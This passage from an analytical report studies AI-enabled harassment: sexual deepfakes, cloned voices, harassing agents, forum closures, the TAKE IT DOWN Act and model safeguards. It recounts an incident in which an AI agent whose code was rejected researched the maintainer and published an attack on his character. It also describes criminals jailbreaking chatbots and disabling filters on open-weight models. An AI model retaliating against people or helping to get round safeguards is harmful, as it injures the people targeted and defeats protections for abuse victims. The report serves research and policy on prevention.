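Later assessments are no easier to score. Burton (2025), in *AI and Serious Online Crime*, judged that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The professionals who took part in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) expected more harm as attackers gained speed, scale and more convincing messages. People who handle abuse every day are well placed to notice what is new, but they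 see few of the people who try a tool and give up.

### The argument from past waves

Many people expect new tools to spread through abuse networks because earlier ones did. Set out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Many people want to watch, humiliate or frighten someone, and lack the means.
2. A new tool provides the means cheaply.
3. Communities and sellers teach or package it, so that beginners can use it.
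4. Use then spreads to more offenders and more kinds of target.
5. Voice cloning and AI agents are cheap and becoming easier to use.
6. They will therefore spread as spyware and sexual deepfakes did.

The spread of spyware supports a forecast of more offenders but not of more kinds of target. Companies packaged the software and forum members helped one another use it, but it still usually required access to the victim's phone. Easier software could lead more husbands to spy on their partners without giving strangers that access.

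Early deepfakes count against the claim that teaching leads to wide use. MrDeepFakes members taught newcomers for years, yet a few hundred people uploaded nearly all the site's videos. Abuse of Grok, however, spread within days without an established community to teach it. This weakens the argument's explanation of how tools spread but makes its conclusion more worrying, because abuse can spread much faster through a mainstream product than through a forum.

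A forecast also depends on which past waves of adoption the forecaster considers. Chatbots sold for crime had sellers, publicity and curious beginners, but interest in them faded within about two years. A forecaster who considers only spyware and deepfakes, which came into wide use, will overestimate how often tools that start this way do the same.

The first premise, that people lack the means, is true of only some acts. Before 2019, few people could make a convincing fake nude of a colleague, but anyone with a phone could frighten her. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that use spreads quickly when lack of skill was the main thing stopping people and a new product makes that skill unnecessary.

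### Slow uptake or a widening threat

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures for cybercrime. In the more dramatic one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", a single person can buy and run an automated criminal gang. In the other, "vibercrime", people use AI for coding and routine tasks, but the criminal economy keeps its basic structure. They conclude that even "vibercrime" may overstate how much AI has disrupted cybercrime so far. Cui and colleagues, writing about sexual images, argue that falling skill requirements let ordinary people become offenders and make virtually anyone a potential target.

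These positions concern different acts, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scammers compete for a limited number of trusting people with money. Forum members who ran romance scams reported that automated messages had made potential victims warier, and some moved to fewer, more personal conversations. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate has no such competitors. Competition among the companies that sell undressing services lowers the price he pays, so a saturated market can increase abuse by their customers.

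Public suspicion also protects people better against some acts than others. Someone who knows that software can imitate her brother's voice may hang up and call him back. But a sexual image can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. The sceptical view should therefore hold up better for acts that deceive the target than for acts that expose her, where the view that the threat is widening should be stronger.

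### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster can work through these questions for each act separately:

1. Name the community, the tool and the act. "AI in stalking" is too broad, whereas "men on infidelity forums using cloned voices to test a partner's loyalty" is specific enough to check.
2. Find out what people use now. If it is free and works, a lower price won't persuade them to switch.
3. Compare the old and new methods by cost per target, skill and risk. Cost per message matters to a spammer but hardly at all to someone with one victim.
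4. Look for teachers and packaged services. Their absence is informative in a community that shares openly, but much less so among people who have reason to keep quiet.
5. Check whether the tool fits the group's norms. Some hackers on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied describe jailbreaking a chatbot as "social engineering", their term for manipulating people. They can thus treat it as a skill they already respect.
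6. Identify the bottleneck, meaning the step that stops most people now.
7. Write down what should have happened by a certain date, and what result would count against the forecast.

A hypothetical example shows why the bottleneck deserves the most attention. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted by an act, 5 percent of them have the skill, and 20 percent would go through with it if they could. That gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 offenders. If a tool raised the share with the skill to 95 percent, there would be 190. But if 90 percent already had the skill, there would be 180 offenders to begin with, and even a tool that anyone could use would add only 20. This calculation assumes that the tool doesn't change people's willingness, though Grok may well have done so by letting users watch others make the same request.

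Current harassment methods are often very simple. According to the US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Arrested for Cyberstalking* (2026), a man allegedly called and texted a former political adviser more than 40 times in less than two months, leaving disturbing messages. If each message took two minutes, 40 would take 80 minutes, so automation would have saved almost no time in this case. It might matter more to someone who has to keep opening new accounts.

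The risk of being reported can also lead harassers to prefer older methods. In August 2026 a Florida man pleaded guilty in a stalking case that followed a report by OpenAI (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). The details here come from IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. The man had told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI alerted the FBI. He harassed her through calls, texts and social media messages, and used phone numbers generated by apps. Nothing in the account suggests that he used ChatGPT to write to her. He received eight years of probation.

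People who read about this case may avoid hosted chatbots or turn to an open-weight model. But according to the same summary, OpenAI rarely goes to the police on its own initiative, so the deterrent may be weak.

### Sexual images of acquaintances

Forecasts of targeted harassment should consider boys and men who know the target, whether or not they belong to an abuse network. With undressing services, they don't need anyone to teach them, and they can easily excuse themselves by saying that a fake hurts nobody. Lack of skill was the main barrier to making still pictures, and it has largely disappeared. The remaining barriers are fear of discovery and trouble finding a working service.

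Price and hardware still limit the use of video. Cui and colleagues report that, for one family of models, making a clip through a paid service costs about 17 times as much as making an image. Running a typical video model at home also takes a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8 for a typical image model. Both the price and the memory requirement should fall as models become more efficient. Videos already made up a third of the fakes on the 4chan request board, so the most likely next change is that their share will rise.

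Harassers may add AI-made fakes to tactics they already use. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) describes federal charges over an alleged months-long campaign that combined fake accounts, racist messages and AI-made nudes. A forecaster who looks only for cases involving nothing but AI images would miss this one.

Official figures will probably lag behind actual uptake. Complaints of intimate image abuse to London's Metropolitan Police rose 120 percent in five years, according to The Independent's *Reports of image-based sexual abuse rise by 120 per cent* (2026), which largely attributes the increase to undressing tools. That averages about 17 percent a year, which looks gradual beside the surge on X. But the total also includes real images, and many victims never complain or never find out. Databases built from news stories will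 also miss most of the private victims. Cui and colleagues found that ten celebrities accounted for 16 percent of all the celebrity fakes on the request board, whereas fakes of private people were scattered over many targets and rarely left the thread where they first appeared.

### Cloned voices

Harassers can use a cloned voice to frighten a target or to impersonate someone she trusts. A harasser can already frighten her with his own voice, a text message or a silent call, so a clone adds little unless he wants to stage something such as a relative's cry for help. To impersonate someone, he needs a recording of that person, a plausible reason to call, and often answers to the target's questions. People who know the family have a large advantage here, as they did with spyware.

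The technology is no longer much of an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. The rate may be lower among people who know the speaker well, such as a daughter hearing her father's voice, and higher when the listener is frightened and on a bad line.

Harassers can learn voice cloning from fraudsters, who also provide some of the packaged services, though members of cybercrime forums disagree about how well it works. Voice cloning fits less well with communities that trade sexual images, because a private phone call leaves nothing to display or collect. The main obstacle is therefore probably the call itself, since the harasser needs a believable pretext and may get only one chance before the target becomes suspicious. Uptake should be moderately fast among people with private knowledge of the target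 and slow among strangers. Confidence in this forecast is low because a victim who was deceived may never report that the voice was a clone.

### Agents that keep up harassment of one person

An incident in February 2026 showed that an AI agent can carry out several steps of an attack on someone's reputation. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code an agent had submitted. The agent then researched his background and published an article attacking his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, which relies on Shambaugh's account. Willison (2026) notes that the agent appeared to be running on OpenClaw, a tool for operating such agents.

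This is evidence of capability but not of adoption, because no abuse network was involved and one article is not a sustained campaign. Bengio and colleagues expect agents to pose greater risks of manipulation than chatbots because they can also research people, buy things and deal with third parties. They mention that an agent could blackmail its target or send them presents. In early 2026 they estimated that agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By December the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a forecast that depends on agents being too weak will soon be out of date.

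Reaching a target who keeps blocking accounts is harder than writing the messages. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people who had chatted for five minutes with a model released in 2024 took it for a human 77 percent of the time. Getting around blocks takes new phone numbers and profiles that platforms don't immediately remove. Some services already supply these to fraudsters, and someone could combine these services with an agent.

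Demand is also uncertain. Members of harassment groups take turns tormenting a target partly because they enjoy it, and automating the harassment removes that pleasure. A man obsessed with a former partner may want her to answer him personally. AI agents would suit harassers who want the target to suffer but get bored or have little time, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

### Ranking the three forecasts

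The table uses the UK government's scale of likelihood. The percentages are judgments based on the evidence above, not model outputs. All three forecasts run to December 31, 2027.

| Act | Expected speed | Expected breadth | Forecast | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of acquaintances | Fast, and already under way | Very broad, since one photograph is enough | Highly likely (80%): in most of the 11 countries UNICEF surveyed, at least as many children report a fake in the past year as before | A repeat survey with the same question finds lower rates in most of them |
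| Cloned voices | Moderate | Mostly people who know the target | Likely (65%): they appear in fewer than 5% of technology-abuse cases at services that ask every client | Several such services find them in 5% or more |
| Agents that sustain harassment | Slow, with a possible sudden jump | Very narrow | Likely (70%): no study documents an abuse network in which 20 or more members use them repeatedly | A study documents one |

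The first place in the ranking is close to certain because that act is already common. The order of the other two is much less certain. There is perhaps a 65 percent chance that more people will use cloned voices than agents for harassment by the end of 2027.

Asking about the past year, as UNICEF does, tests a forecast better than asking whether something has ever happened, because a lifetime total can keep rising after the abuse has slowed. Hardly any service yet keeps the records needed to test the forecast for cloned voices, so a service that wants to test it would have to start asking clients in early 2027.

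The forecast for agents could go unchallenged simply because nobody has looked for evidence against it. Studies take a year or more to appear, and court cases often take longer. A forecaster should therefore revise it as soon as a seller offers ongoing harassment of a named person and attracts repeat customers. Buyers would then need no more skill than customers of an undressing service.

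## Closing forums and criminalising content

Governments and companies often respond to abuse networks by closing the places where members meet or by making the content illegal. A closure nearly always looks successful at first because the closed site goes quiet. Whether it protects anyone depends on whether the members join another forum, form a private group or give up.

### Telling suppression from displacement

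Closing a forum can suppress some abuse and displace the rest. If a forum with 1,000 posts a week closes and its rivals gain 600 posts a week, then 600 weekly posts have moved and 400 have disappeared. An analyst has to count posts on both the closed forum and its rivals to avoid mistaking this partial reduction for complete success or failure.

The rivals might also have grown without the closure, especially when fakes are getting easier to make. The analyst therefore has to estimate how many posts they would have had if nobody had intervened. A synthetic control does this by blending several series that the intervention should not have affected:

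estimate(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)

Each Y is the number of posts in one comparison section of a site in week t. The weights, w, cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Software chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the comparison sections follow the section of interest as closely as possible before the intervention. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual number of posts in the section of interest and this average after the intervention.

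In a hypothetical example, a forum section for sexual fakes gets 1,000 posts a week before a new law and 1,100 after it. Over the same period, one comparison section goes from 600 to 660 and another from 1,400 to 1,700. Weighting these two equally gives a synthetic control of 1,000 posts a week before the law and 1,180 after it. The section for sexual fakes therefore gets 100 more posts a week than before the law but 80 fewer than the synthetic control, which would be evidence that the law suppressed posting.

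The method gives wrong results if the law also changes behavior in the comparison sections, if the blend never fitted well, or if something else affects the section of interest at the same time. An improvement in AI image tools, for instance, would increase the number of AI fakes without affecting ordinary pornography.

### The House vote and the end of MrDeepFakes

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. A week after the vote, MrDeepFakes announced its closure. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the two events as one intervention and estimate its effect on three other sites through September 2025.

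The researchers studied 4chan's board for adult requests and other sites whose names they withheld. Website A is a large forum with a section for AI fakes of adults who count as famous enough. Website B is an image site where users sort their own posts into categories such as "AI-generated". The comparison series came from other pornographic sections of the same site. The researchers counted weekly posts and, except on 4chan, newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

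| Series | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Error ratio | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI fakes, posts | +737 | 79.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, AI fakes, new contributors | +111 | 25.8 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated", posts | +103 | 68.0 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated", new contributors | +11 | 15.4 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes", posts | +17 | 6.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
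| Website B, "Celebrities", posts | −65 | 27.1 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests, posts | +3,294 | 43.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

In the 23 weeks after the vote, the extra posts on Website A totalled about 17,000, or roughly 23 percent of all posts in that section during the study. The equivalent shares are about 15 percent on the 4chan board and 5 percent in Website B's AI category. The 4chan figure covers every post on the board, including replies and chat. The researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that opened threads and found that 86.1 percent were requests for sexual fakes.

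The error ratio shows whether the gap between a series and its blend grew after the intervention. The researchers squared each weekly gap, averaged the squares before and after the intervention, and divided the second average by the first. If the gap is always 10 posts before and 80 after, the ratio is 6,400 / 100 = 64. They then ran placebo tests, calculating the ratio for each comparison section as if the intervention had happened there. If the intervention made no difference, the section for fakes should be no more likely than any other to have the highest ratio.

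The p-value is the rank divided by the number of sections in the ranking, so first place among 27 gives 1/27, or 0.037. 4chan has only 12 other adult boards, and three of them dropped out of the ranking. That left ten boards, including the one for requests, so the smallest p-value the test could produce was 1/10. A p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05 would have required at least 20 comparison boards.

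Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the 4chan result as significant because it reached the minimum. That standard is generous, since a board picked at random would come first one time in ten. Half of the 12 other boards are also for drawn pornography, and their users may have little in common with people who request fakes of a classmate.

Still, five of the seven series came first in their rankings. The series overlap, because more contributors usually means more posts, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The AI sections probably grew unusually fast in 2025.

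### Why the cause is uncertain

The growth on Website A began too early to be a response to the House vote or the closure. Posts began to exceed the blend in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before either event. The Senate had already approved the bill in February, so some users may have anticipated the law. The UK's Online Safety Act also required sites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by March 16.

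The researchers reran the analysis with March 16 as the starting date. The average gap in posts hardly changed (763 instead of 737), but the error ratio rose from 79 to 635, mainly because the weeks in which the series had already diverged no longer counted in the "before" period. The earlier date therefore fits the data better, which weakens the case that the April and May events were the cause.

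4chan has a different problem, because an incident took the whole site offline from April 14 to April 25 and the House voted three days later. Posts on the request board and in the blend didn't return to their earlier trend until about May 19. The request board was below its blend before the outage and rose above it afterwards. This may only mean that people with an unfilled request came back sooner than people who were browsing.

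Users on Website B choose the categories for their posts, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some may have changed how they labeled them. If people had relabeled the same kind of picture, the fall of 65 posts a week under "Celebrities" would account for more than half of the rise under "AI-generated", though the fall was not statistically significant. Posts under "AI-generated" also dipped slightly until mid-June, and the increase should have come sooner if people had moved there from MrDeepFakes.

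In the same weeks, on April 23, a major model-sharing platform changed its content rules, which could have sent some of its users elsewhere. Better image tools could also have produced the same pattern without any action by Congress, because the comparison sections would have benefited less from them.

The study also cannot show that activity moved from MrDeepFakes, since it did not track any of that site's users. Former MrDeepFakes contributors are unlikely to account for most of the growth. The site had 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts when Han and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, or about 160 posts a week over its lifetime. Website A alone gained more than four times as many posts a week. Its extra newly active contributors add up to about 2,500 in 23 weeks, although someone who left for two months and returned would be counted twice. Some of the growth could have come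 from people who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes and now began to post, or from members re-uploading videos they had saved. It seems at least as likely that new people took up the practice.

The study also does not measure total activity. It leaves out private groups, undressing services and images that people never post, and it counts posts rather than views. The closure of MrDeepFakes could have greatly reduced viewing without reducing the number of posts anywhere.

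The study is therefore good evidence that the prospect of a federal law and the loss of the best-known site did not visibly reduce posting on three other sites within five months. It is weak evidence for Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's stronger claim that the Act's passage caused an increase on both 4chan and Website B.

### Enforcement since the Act took effect

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, the criminal ban applied from May 19, 2025, when the president signed the law, and the platforms' duties from May 19, 2026. The 2025 data therefore don't measure how well compulsory removal works.

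The criminal ban covers only publishing, so someone who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it on his phone does not break it. For fakes of adults, prosecutors must also show that the person depicted is identifiable and did not consent, that the content is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. Medeiros and colleagues point out that such laws also overlook the people who supply tools and guides. In their data, which begin three weeks after the ban took effect, many forum members knew about the rules but were not worried about them.

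In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. It was the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. In New York, prosecutors charged two men with posting thousands of fakes. The victims included celebrities, elected officials and acquaintances of the defendants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

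In September an Ohio man, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15 Years* that he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His sentence is therefore not a guide to the usual penalty for posting a fake.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces platforms' duties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In May the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a valid removal request or offer no way to make one. It also wrote to 12 undressing services that appeared to have no removal process, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but said the letters were not a formal finding. Fifteen large companies, including Meta, X, Reddit and Discord,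 also received letters, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, an overview by NCOSE, a campaign group that had lobbied for the law.

A removal process should help most on large platforms, where an image can otherwise stay up for months. It has limited use on 4chan, where posts often vanish within days anyway and the picture may already have reached people who know the victim. It does little against an undressing service that sends the picture straight to the customer.

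In late September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have brought a public case against a platform so far. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether images now come down faster, whether they reappear, or whether people post fewer of them. Researchers could answer the first question by repeating the University of Michigan experiment on X. If the new duty works, X's response to reports of non-consensual nudity should no longer lag so far behind its response to copyright complaints.

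### Reddit, Kiwi Farms and denial-of-service sites

Closures of other kinds of communities have left better data. The table includes the earlier Reddit ban on deepfakes for comparison.

| Intervention | Size of the effect | Duration | Where activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit bans r/deepfakes, February 2018 | Successor forum had less than a tenth of the posts of r/deepfakes' busiest month | Years, for forum discussion | MrDeepFakes and probably chat groups |
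| Police seize 15 denial-of-service sites, December 2018 | Significantly fewer attacks | A few weeks | Other sites, and at least one new domain |
| Companies drop Kiwi Farms, autumn 2022 | Activity roughly halved | At least until the end of 2022 | Telegram during outages, then back to the forum |
| Police seize 49 denial-of-service domains, December 2022 | 20–40% fewer attacks | At most about six weeks | Returning sites and probably competitors |
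| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | Minimal | No clear effect | All the seized sites returned |

Reddit controls everything on its platform, so it can delete a community's archive along with the community. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reviews studies of such bans. Some studies found that banning users reduced activity and hostility on Reddit itself. Others tracked users who moved to new sites. After Reddit banned r/incels in 2017, two independent forums appeared and grew rapidly. Supporters of Donald Trump who left a banned community for their own website posted less there, but their posts were more toxic.

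Kiwi Farms was harder to close because it ran its own site and could restore everything from backups. It is the largest and longest-running harassment forum, and its members have targeted feminists, transgender people and autistic people, among others. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. She began a campaign on Twitter, and on September 3 Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, stopped protecting the forum. Other companies followed, including some of the largest internet carriers.

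The forum was completely offline for about 15 days in two periods. Its members moved to Telegram during the outages and returned as soon as they could, without shifting significantly to its main rival. By the end of the year, posts, threads, visits and active users had all fallen by about half. The campaigners mostly lost interest within weeks, while the forum's operator kept finding new suppliers.

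Vu and colleagues report that about 87 percent of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. The 87 percent figure overstates the effect because the researchers included everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of the 52,430 casual users must have left years before the disruption. The fall of about half in current activity is a much better measure, though it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison.

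Their own data suggest that newcomers joined more slowly after the disruption, although they also say it drew many. From July 1 until just before the campaign began, the number of people who had ever taken part rose by about 1,900, or some 250 a week. In the 17 weeks after Cloudflare withdrew, 1,571 new usernames appeared, or about 92 a week. Searches for the forum had jumped sevenfold in early September, so the publicity did make people curious, but apparently too few of them joined to make up for the outages and changing addresses.

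Some sites charge a few dollars for a denial-of-service attack, which floods someone's internet connection or website with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can record these attacks all over the world, whichever site sold them. This lets them measure the harm directly, which nobody can yet do for sexual fakes.

Police seized 15 of these sites in December 2018. Within three days, one was back under a new address and among the million most visited websites, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). Its owner had registered the new address six months earlier, and customers' old passwords still worked.

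In December 2022 police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest sites, about half of all those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but visits to their new addresses were 80 to 90 percent lower. Attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 percent, and for six weeks at most, so the fall in visits to the returning sites greatly overstates the damage to the market. Some customers presumably moved to one of the many sites that police had not seized.

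The second wave, in May 2023, had little effect on attacks. But discussions among users suggest that repeated action made the trade feel less safe, and some operators left. That effect would be easy to miss in weekly counts.

These studies all measure activity online, and a fall in posts need not mean a fall in harm. In a comparable case, two large sites for advertising commercial sex closed two weeks after the US Congress passed the sex trafficking laws FOSTA and SESTA in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found no apparent effect on violence against women or arrests for prostitution. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on offshore sites beyond the reach of American courts.

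### What a closure can still achieve

Closing a forum can reduce the number of people who join it, because someone who is only curious may give up after finding a dead link. A committed member will look for the new address. As in the Bass model, the reduction lasts only if some of the curious people never come back. The benefit is smaller where people can use an undressing service or a chatbot instead.

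A closure can also destroy an archive. Up to late 2023, the videos on MrDeepFakes drew an average of about five million views a week. A maker can upload a new video elsewhere in minutes, but rebuilding a large, searchable collection takes much longer. The closure also removed the forum's face-swapping guides. People will have saved copies of some of this material, and operators with good backups can restore all of it, as Kiwi Farms did. Police should therefore try to seize a site's data as well as its web address. They should also keep a copy as evidence for victims, who may otherwise lose the only proof of who posted their picture.

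Even a temporary closure gives victims time. A target whose address is circulating on a harassment forum can use a two-week closure to change phone numbers, warn relatives or move. An outage may also keep a faked sexual image from new viewers while the person depicted asks search engines and other sites to remove it. In *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, SWGfL, the British charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, welcomed the end of MrDeepFakes as a milestone but called it "one small brick removed from a towering wall". It noted that most of the tools are on reputable platforms.

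Despite these benefits, the forum that replaces a closed one may be worse. Part of this risk is a statistical illusion caused by averaging. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, 100 of them extreme, and a closure leaves 300 members, 80 of them extreme. The extreme share rises from 10 to 27 percent, even though the number of extreme members falls. In a study that reports only the average hostility of posts, this would look like radicalization.

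Some people become more hostile, at least for a while. Newcomers to Kiwi Farms scored about 2 to 2.5 times as high on toxicity in the first two weeks after the disruption, then gradually fell to the level of older members. These newcomers made up about a seventh of the people who posted after the disruption. If they also wrote a seventh of the posts, even the higher figure would raise the forum's average toxicity by only about a fifth, and halving the number of posts would easily outweigh that. But half of the core members stayed, and a few determined people can organize a hoax call to the police. The researchers had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether targets were safer.

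The more serious problem with closing forums for sexual fakes is that their successors may be hidden. When the largest hacking forum closed its section for denial-of-service services in 2016, customers scattered to separate channels on Discord and Telegram. Medeiros and colleagues describe something similar in the deepfake forums, whose members share files through short-lived hosting services and private messaging apps. Such places are harder for newcomers to find, which is a gain, but they are also harder for victims, researchers and police to find.

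Whether to close a forum therefore depends on who uses it. The case for closure is strong when an open site attracts curious newcomers, appears in searches for a victim's name, and holds an archive that would be hard to replace. It is weaker for a small group of experienced members who already have each other's contact details, particularly if investigators are learning from what they post.

It also matters whether anyone is left to reopen the site. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson doubt that cutting off one supplier after another will work unless the authorities can also stop the people who maintain the forum. The June 2026 seizure is a chance to test this because it came with an arrest in France. After the 2022 seizures, police redirected visitors to a page that the researchers hosted, and its records showed how many people kept coming and where they tried to go next. A similar page on the seized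 deepfake domains, combined with counts of new fakes on other sites, could show how many visitors moved elsewhere and how many gave up.

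## Restricting tools, hosting, payment and promotion

After a forum closes, its members' tools still work. Making a fake requires a model and a computer to run it on. People who would rather pay for the result need a service they can find and a way to pay it. Each of these usually depends on a company that could refuse to provide it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which a few developers and model-sharing sites supply a much larger number of people who modify models, run apps and post the results. A refusal by one of those developers or sites should therefore affect more people than a refusal further down the chain, provided they can't get the same thing elsewhere.

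### Safeguards as friction

Developers can enforce restrictions on an image model more easily when they run it themselves, as two releases from 2022 show. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 only as a hosted product. The company filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked celebrities' names in requests, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual fakes of particular people. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, with a license and a filter for explicit images. Nobody could enforce the license on a private computer, users could easily switch off the filter, and modified versions became effective tools for making sexual fakes.

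The comparison favors safeguards, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Anyone frustrated by DALL-E 2 had to wait only four months for a model without working restrictions, and then had little reason to keep attacking DALL-E 2.

The cybercrime forums offer better evidence of how safeguards affect people who keep trying. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members turned to jailbreaks for models they could run offline once jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots rarely lasted more than a week. The offline jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the models, but these models are slower and worse and need expensive hardware. The safeguards pushed these people toward inferior tools but did not stop them. Hughes and colleagues argue that this friction matters most for anyone trying to build a business, since a service that breaks every few days is hard to sell. It matters much less to someone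 with a single target, who may only need a jailbreak that works for one evening.

Sellers of sexual images also seem to avoid restricted products. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman studied 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Only 4.2 percent mentioned Midjourney, a hosted image generator, compared with 47.4 percent of listings in the site's ordinary AI art category. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight alternative, appeared in 24.3 percent of the sexual listings and 21.1 percent of the ordinary ones. Midjourney's safeguards are a likely reason so few of the sexual listings mentioned it.

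A safety filter shipped with a downloadable model is a weak safeguard. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined 1,141 full image models advertised by their makers for purposes that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. Only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it. Developers can instead leave explicit pictures out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn to make them. This is harder to undo, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that models trained this way have still produced sexual images of children, and people can retrain an open-weight model on whatever they like.

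Developers cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, so better practice can only limit the misuse of future ones. That may not achieve much for still pictures, because the existing models are already good enough for abuse. Video models have more room to improve, and few developers supply them. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular families of open-weight video models and found that one accounted for 94 percent of the explicit videos on Civitai, a large model-sharing site. But the same family accounted for 91 percent of the other videos there, so its dominance mostly reflects general popularity. If its developer had trained it more carefully, some users would probably have chosen the next most popular family.

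### What a price can reveal about safeguards

The price of fakes could be used to measure how strong a product's safeguards are. A seller who has to find new jailbreaks and replace suspended accounts must charge for the extra work, so stronger safeguards should raise prices. This works only while the seller depends on the safeguarded product.

Suppose a seller can make an image with a hosted product, which costs 2 cents in fees and 10 cents in effort and lost accounts, or with an open-weight model, which costs 5 cents in rented computing power. Competition should push the price of an image toward 5 cents. If the company behind the hosted product makes its safeguards twice as hard to get around, the cost of using that product rises to 22 cents, but the price stays at 5. If the safeguards fail and getting around them costs only 1 cent, the cost falls to 3 cents and the price should follow.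 In a market like this, an observer can tell from prices that safeguards have collapsed, but not that they have improved.

Computing costs and competition also affect the price. Free credits can bring it below the cost of production, and a payment ban can raise it by making the business riskier, even if safeguards stay the same.

The price of a jailbreak for one particular product would be more informative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays people to report jailbreaks. It also buys them on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend, and uses them to repair its safeguards. Separately, the developer hires attackers to measure how much effort each harmful request takes. A low price would be a warning about that product, though a high price could just mean that few people were selling jailbreaks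 for it.

### Models of real people on Civitai

LoRAs made model-sharing sites important to abusers, because someone who finds a finished file for a particular woman doesn't need to collect photographs or train a model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, nearly all on Civitai. By December 2024, users there had tagged 34,439 models as depicting a celebrity, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Some of those depicted were minor internet personalities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer check of about 2,000 models on two sites, 96 percent depicted women.

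Makers had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and fewer than 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw". These tags probably understate how many of the models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them. A maker could stay within the rules by advertising a model with clothed pictures.

Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model, about half had shared only one, while one user had shared 975. Tips for all these models came to about $1,500, or some four cents per model, so tips alone can't have motivated many of the makers. Most of the paid requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied on Civitai were for LoRAs, which the buyer could reuse and pass on, rather than for single images.

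Civitai itself needed money, but a payment company's written policy had not been enough to restrict it. 404 Media had reported earlier that Stripe did business with Civitai even though Stripe's rules excluded adult services. On April 23, 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card payments still ended on May 23 (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

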